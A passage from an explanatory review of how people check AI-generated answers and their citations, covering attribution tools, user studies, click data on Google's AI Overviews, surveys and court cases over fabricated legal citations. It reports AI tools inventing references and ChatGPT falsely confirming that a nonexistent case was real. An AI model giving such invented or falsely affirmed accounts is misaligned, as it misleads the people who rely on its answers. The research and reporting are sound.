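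Software could instead search the table for a matching number after the text is written, but the same number often appears in several places. In basketball reports, this simpler method linked to the right entry 35% to 46% of the time, compared with more than 99% for SymGen.

The researchers then asked 60 people to check basketball reports against tables of match statistics. Each person checked two reports with links and two without, and about half the reports contained an error. People took an average of 1.98 minutes with links and 2.50 minutes without, so the links cut the time by about 20%. They found errors equally often with and without links. Most participants (83%) agreed that the links made the task easier.

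Such a link shows where a number came from, but the number can still be the wrong one. To plant errors, the researchers replaced one placeholder with another whose value was close to the original. In a practice example, the report gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. The link showed that the 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. The number matched its source, so readers could catch the error only by noticing that the source was about something else.

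People may also check answers faster but miss more errors. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that connect the steps of a model's reasoning to facts in the question. People judged answers in about 47 seconds with highlights and 62 without. With highlights, they recognised right answers more often (84.5% compared with 78.8%) but wrong answers less often. The highlights apparently made both right and wrong answers look more reliable, as explanations did in the other experiments.

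SymGen's links are fixed when the model writes the text, whereas LAQuer, described earlier, lets readers choose which words to check. Suppose a reader selects "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about labelling genetically modified food. Hirsch and colleagues first have a model rewrite the selection so that it makes sense alone, replacing "they" with "consumers". A model then searches the source documents for the words that support the rewritten statement.

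Showing extracts instead of full documents greatly reduces how much people have to read. For uncited answers to open-ended questions, the source text shrank from about 4,600 words to 38, not counting common words such as "the". But the extracts often left out something important. When Hirsch and colleagues checked a small sample by hand, the full documents supported 91% of the selected statements, while the extracts supported about 60%. For summaries of news articles, support fell from about 92% to 39%.

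One extract covered the issues raised at a confirmation hearing but not the fact that the hearing was for the Supreme Court. A reader who saw only that extract might wrongly conclude that this detail in the summary was made up. Letting people expand the extract to see the surrounding text could help. Hirsch and colleagues simulated the selections with software, so their work does not show whether LAQuer helps people check faster or catch more errors.

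### From quotation to free summary

An answer's wording also affects how easily people can compare it with its source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared five kinds of answer:

- Extracts from sources, like those in a list of search results.
- Short quotations joined by a few linking words.
- Paraphrases that keep all the information in the quotations.
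- Condensed answers that may leave out details and draw conclusions, but add no new claims.
- Free summaries that may also include claims without a source.

For example, one question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The answer made of quotations stated that one director was Argentine and the other British, but neither it nor the paraphrase answered the question. The condensed answer began with "No" and then gave the two nationalities.

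The extracts were passages taken directly from the sources, and GPT-4 wrote the other four kinds of answer from the same material. The researchers also tested Google Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 answered first and Google's software added citations. Thirty-one paid raters judged how useful the answers were and used the rating software to time themselves as they checked whether each sentence was fully supported.

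Raters found the freer answers more fluent and useful, but also harder to check. They took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although both contained the same information. In both cases a reader has to make sure that the answer doesn't take the source out of context, but with a paraphrase the reader also has to decide whether the new words mean the same thing. Sentences in some of the freest answers took about three times as long to check as quoted ones.

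These times are for single sentences, so they may exaggerate the extra work of checking a whole answer. Condensed answers give the reader less text to check, averaging 33 words compared with 57 for answers made of quotations.

Citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, also fell as answers became freer. It was only 43.4% when GPT-4 answered before the software looked for sources, and 15.0% for Gemini, which the researchers tested in August and September 2024. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% when GPT-4 wrote from selected quotations, even when the answers were condensed. Worledge and colleagues counted a citation as precise if it supported at least one claim in its sentence, a looser standard than full support.

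The reported gain in usefulness, as much as 200%, is hard to interpret because raters used a scale from 1 to 3. A 200% gain on that scale would require a rise from the lowest score to the highest, so the figure may depend on how the researchers converted the scores.

An exact quotation can also mislead, because its source may not present the quoted words as true. One answer quoted the statement that the right to property in India is a "legal right but not a Fundamental Right", but the words came from a multiple-choice question that asked students which of several statements were correct. Such errors were rare, affecting three of the 1,383 citations in the answers made of quotations.

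Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for work such as legal research, where mistakes have serious consequences and the sources already use suitable language. A patient who wants to understand a medical record needs simpler wording, so for such cases they suggest paraphrases or condensed answers, though these are harder to check. They acknowledge that none of the five kinds of answer is both very useful and very easy to check.

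### Marking doubtful content

Another approach is to show people which part of an answer most needs checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, using a tool that gave no sources. Participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either a search engine or a language model. People using the model averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and did about as well on easy comparisons. On the last comparison, the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people using the model chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

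In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3, an older model. Some saw red marks on measurements to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw green marks on the remaining measurements, and a control group saw no marks. On the comparison with the faulty answer, accuracy was 26% without marks, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours.

The marks worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. In the control group, the tool misled all 19 people who asked it to compare the cars directly, and only two of them asked a useful follow-up question. Among people who saw marks and began with the same kind of question, 15 of 31 followed up on the faulty comparison. Only five of 24 had followed up on the previous comparison, which was correct. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people checked right and wrong answers about equally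 often.

A red mark directs people to a particular number and leaves them to check whether it is right, without recommending either car. This differs from an explanation that supports the whole answer. Green marks are closer to that kind of explanation because they encourage people to accept a number.

The marks were unusually reliable in this experiment because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for every question except the first in the last comparison. Wrong numbers tended to have red marks, and asking again usually produced the right ones. In everyday use, a model can give a high probability to a wrong number, which would then have a green mark or none. Asking the same model again might produce the same mistake.

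*PaperTrail* (2026) describes other research in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Even in Spatharioti and colleagues' favourable conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. Participants who saw the marks were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources for its numbers.

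## Ordinary use: click records, surveys and cases of false citations

People in an experiment know somebody is watching, and judging an answer is often their only task. At home or at work they have other things to do, so they may check less. Browsing records, surveys and known cases of false citations give some idea of what happens there, though none directly measures how often people catch wrong answers.

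### Clicks on the sources in Google's summaries

In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers record the web pages they visited. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes what they did after each Google search. About 18% of the 68,879 different searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

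| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site (calculated) | 65% | 69% |

The overviews may not have caused these differences. Google produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and a person who asks a question may only want a short answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, adjusted for the wording and length of each search and for people's habits. People were still less likely to click a result and more likely to end the session when an overview appeared, but the researchers do not claim that this proves cause and effect.

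The 1% figure is approximate. Pew did not record what was on people's screens, so it ran the same searches again in April and used those results to work out which links people had probably seen. It counted only the first three sources in each overview, so it missed some clicks on the rest. But if a link appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted every click on it as a click on the overview. Chapekis and colleagues add that a phone might show no sources until the reader tapped "Show more", so opening one could take two steps.

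People rarely followed references before AI summaries existed, either. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views (0.29% overall, 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones). Readers clicked more often on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it contained.

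People use encyclopedias and search engines for different purposes, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the Wikipedia figure makes it hard to attribute the low rate in Pew's data to AI alone.

If only 1% of readers open a source, then even if they notice every error, they will reject only one in 100 of the wrong answers that readers would otherwise have accepted. Any larger effect would have to come from people who see the links without opening them, or who check in some other way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, people clicked in about a quarter of cases.

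### Field experiments with Google Search

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on the ordinary browsing of 1,065 Americans. For two weeks, a browser extension hid AI Overviews from some participants and moved the other Google results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. Participants generally did not work out what the researchers had changed.

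Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people in the control group clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. Overviews reduced these clicks by about 38%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a reduction of 39.8% from a later version of the paper. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

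Reid (2025), Google's head of search, describes AI's effect on search more favourably, writing in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people are happier and search more than ever. If the remaining clicks really are of higher quality, people might be opening fewer pages but reading them more carefully.

Agarwal and Sen's results do not support this. They found no difference in how often the two groups searched. People who clicked through after seeing an overview also spent about as long on the websites as people who had not seen one, according to the Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. Time on a page is a crude measure of careful reading, but it provides no evidence here that fewer but more attentive readers made up for the lost visits.

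Google's AI Mode replaces the usual results page with a conversation. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) describes a field experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues with 1,100 participants. Some could use only AI Mode, for one week according to *Studie* (Dobler, 2026). The restriction lowered the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website by 18.8 percentage points. Removing both AI Mode and AI Overviews raised that share by 8.8 points.

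People who had to use AI Mode also had less trust in the information they found on Google. In the experiments on trust, adding links to an otherwise unchanged answer raised trust slightly. Here, the whole search page changed, and participants complained about fewer and less varied sources and difficulty reaching particular websites. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points, so they may have opened some of the missing sources through Bing or DuckDuckGo.

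Agarwal and Sen also had an AI Mode group. According to PPC Land, those who stayed in it made 0.36 clicks on outside sites per search, against 0.53 in the comparison group. But many participants left or bypassed the extension. The people who remained probably liked AI Mode more than most, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### Why a click is an imperfect measure of checking

Suppose an AI Overview gives the wrong year for the opening of a museum, and four people see it:

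- Ana notices a different year in the text under an ordinary search result and rejects the answer.
- Ben searches again using different words and finds the right year.
- Carla opens the cited page to buy a ticket.
- Dev opens the cited page to check the year but skims past it.

A click record would include Carla and Dev but not Ana or Ben, although only Ana and Ben detected the error and Carla was not checking. Pew's figures have a similar limitation, since they include Ben among the people who continued searching and do not distinguish Carla from Dev. The records would also omit checks people made by asking a colleague or using another device.

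Ana's method may be common. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, seeing Google's first three results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers, even though they couldn't open the pages. AI Overviews appear on the same screen as ordinary results, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has only its own links beside it. A low click rate is therefore less worrying for an overview than for a chatbot.

The fall in clicks after Google adds a summary is even harder to interpret as a fall in checking, because many people used to open a page to find an answer and had none yet to check. With a summary they can stop sooner, though they lose some of the practice in judging sources that Shah and Bender value.

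Many answers also don't need checking. A person who asks how many ounces are in a pound may recognize the right answer, and a wrong answer about a film's running time does little harm. It would be more useful to know how often people check answers that are wrong and matter to them. Pew did not assess whether the overviews were right, so we can't tell from its data whether the few clicks went to the answers that most needed checking.

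### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Thirty-nine said they never checked its answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they checked some of the time. Common methods included searching elsewhere, reviewing the chatbot's sources and looking at what other people had written about the topic online. Comparing several chatbots was among the least common.

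The most common reason for checking was to make sure the information was accurate for the person's own use (58.5%), followed by to be sure before passing it on (52.2%). Only 38.9% gave the importance of the subject as a reason.

The same people agreed only weakly with statements describing their habits. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 3.41 for often double-checking answers, 3.12 for not checking unless an answer seems obviously false, and 3.10 for assuming that answers are right until proven otherwise. Someone who follows either of the last two rules will miss most plausible errors.

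About 81% of respondents recalled at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, though a third of them said it happened rarely. The 19% who recalled none may have received good answers or may have missed the bad ones. Nearly all respondents (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy, but the survey did not test whether they could.

The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, aged 16 to 29, gave some reasons for not checking sources. One skipped them when in a rush, and also saw no need to check answers a chatbot gave with high confidence, thinking it had already verified them. Another said a link made it seem that the chatbot "actually went in and did research", although this person had followed links to websites that did not exist. The interviewees preferred to see the relevant extract from a source beside the claim, so they could check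 it without searching through a page.

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States for its *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025). Among those who had seen AI answers in search results, about a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources, a slightly larger group said they sometimes did, and 28% said rarely or never.

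People who trusted AI answers said they clicked through more often. This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which people who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to look at websites, and people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. People who like AI search may click its links to read more about a subject rather than to check the answer, and people who distrust it may scroll past the whole answer. Regular clickers may also have come to trust AI answers because the sources usually supported them. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

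### Reported and recorded checking

Almost everyone in Warren and colleagues' survey said they checked at least sometimes, whereas people in Pew's data opened a cited source on only 1% of visits. These findings are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. Suppose someone sees 20 AI Overviews a month and has a 1% chance of opening a source each time. The chance of opening at least one source in a year is 1 − 0.99^240, or about 91%. That person could truthfully report checking sometimes, despite opening a source for only about 1 overview in 100.

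The Reuters Institute's figures are harder to explain this way, since a third of people who saw AI answers said they always or often clicked. If a third of Pew's participants had opened a source on at least half of their visits, and that third had seen a typical share of the overviews, the overall rate would have been at least 16%. The surveys covered different people and countries, and clicking habits may have changed after March 2025, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

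Some of the gap probably comes from memory, since people are more likely to remember the few searches that mattered enough to investigate than the many that didn't. They may also give the answer that sounds responsible. Yazan and colleagues' participants likewise reported more selective checking than their browsing records showed.

### How researchers check references

Academics have more training in judging sources than most people, and a false reference can damage their work. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics, from doctoral students to faculty, use language models for research they had already planned. The participants chose their own tools and thought aloud for half an hour. They did not know that the study was about verification.

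Even these users had trouble finding out where an answer came from, and some answers did not match their sources. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they cited in the text, so a participant could not tell what the extra ones were for. ChatGPT sometimes gave citations within the text, sometimes only a list of links, and sometimes no sources. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its built-in tool for double-checking answers.

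Some participants checked whether a source existed, and others whether it was authoritative. A reader who confirms that a paper exists may feel that the checking is done without knowing whether the paper is any good or supports the claim.

Reviewers provide another check before a journal or conference publishes a paper. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* reports interviews with 12 reviewers and a survey of 203. The interviewees checked only some citations and differed in which ones they chose. The paper also reports on the reviewer guidelines of six major computing conferences. Only one conference encouraged reviewers to look up cited work, and it did not specify which citations or how many.

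Papers at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, cited about 15 works on average in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. A reviewer who spent five minutes checking each of 80 references would need more than six and a half hours, not counting the rest of the review.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers' citation habits with 94 valid responses. Of the authors, 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly. About three-quarters of all respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors, so many authors who skip the check expect that reviewers will probably skip it too.

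### Cases in which somebody caught a false citation

Court cases provide more detail about who missed a false citation and who found it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find earlier rulings that would help. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it in March 2023 without reading the rulings.

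Several of the cited cases did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with the reference 925 F.3d 1339. Such a reference gives the volume and first page of a ruling in a published series, so any lawyer can look it up. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel searched too and could not find them either. The page where *Varghese* supposedly began was part of a ruling in an unrelated case.

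Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies of the missing rulings. Schwartz obtained text for them from ChatGPT, and the lawyers filed it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes, but this check relied on the system that had made the error. In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, incorrect citations passed through two law firms. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at the other, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited rulings did not exist.

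Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to oversee part of the case, caught the error. He wrote in his order that the brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, enough to look up the rulings. When he asked about the two he could not find, the lawyers sent a corrected version that still contained other false material from the AI tools. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Wilner had no particular suspicion when he began looking, so he might have missed the problem if the argument had interested him less.

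Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, caught errors in a 2025 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. He noticed a book attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title did not fit her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

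In all three cases, the person who first used the false citation could have exposed it in minutes. The citation was useful because it gave somebody else a precise claim to test. If Schwartz had written only that courts had often allowed such late claims, Avianca's lawyers would have had to search the case law to dispute it. Because he named *Varghese* and gave a page number, they could check that page and find something else there. Rudge did not need to search at first, since he knew the supposed author's work.

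These were favourable conditions for catching an error. Avianca paid lawyers to look for weaknesses in the other side's brief, and legal databases are complete enough that a ruling's absence is strong evidence that it was invented. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no opponent with a reason to check the answer. All three cases also involved sources that did not exist, which are easier to expose than a real ruling that a lawyer has subtly misdescribed.

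Liu, Stammbach and Henderson counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, which confirms that the court cases were not isolated. But their count includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem, so it doesn't show whether courts catch nearly all false citations or only a small share. Growth in the count could reflect more false citations or better detection, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

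### References that nobody caught

Xu, Qiu and colleagues looked for unnoticed errors. They built software called CiteVerifier and ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight AI and computer security research venues.

1. The software extracts the title, authors and other details from each reference.
2. It looks for the title in academic databases and then on the web.
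3. It measures how closely the cited title resembles the best match. A score of 0.9 or below, equivalent to a difference of more than one or two words in a long title, counts as a failure.
4. If it finds no match, a language model reads the reference again in case the software had extracted the title wrongly.

The software flagged 2,530 references. A team of 16 people then spent about a month checking them by hand and confirmed that 739 references in 604 papers were invalid. About one in 3,000 of all references was invalid, but 1.07% of papers contained at least one. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

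Language models are a plausible cause of the increase. When Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references on computer science topics, the share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95% across models. But people also made up or garbled references before chatbots existed, and the software cannot identify who or what produced a particular one. The rate in published work is also far below the rates in the test, perhaps because many authors find their references in other ways or remove most invented ones before publication.

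Authors and reviewers had missed all 739 false references in this audit, which makes it a useful complement to the list of court filings, where somebody caught the errors. Neither source gives the share of false references that people catch. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many false references authors and reviewers had already removed from the same papers.

The audit also probably finds the easiest kind of error to detect, because the software compares only titles. If an author cites a real paper for something it does not contain, the reference passes. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification* describes how long such an error can last. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not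 addictive.

In 2017, Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of those citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients, though much opioid addiction arises among people who take the drugs at home. The letter existed and the references to it were accurate, so a reader who checked only that the source was real would have found nothing wrong.
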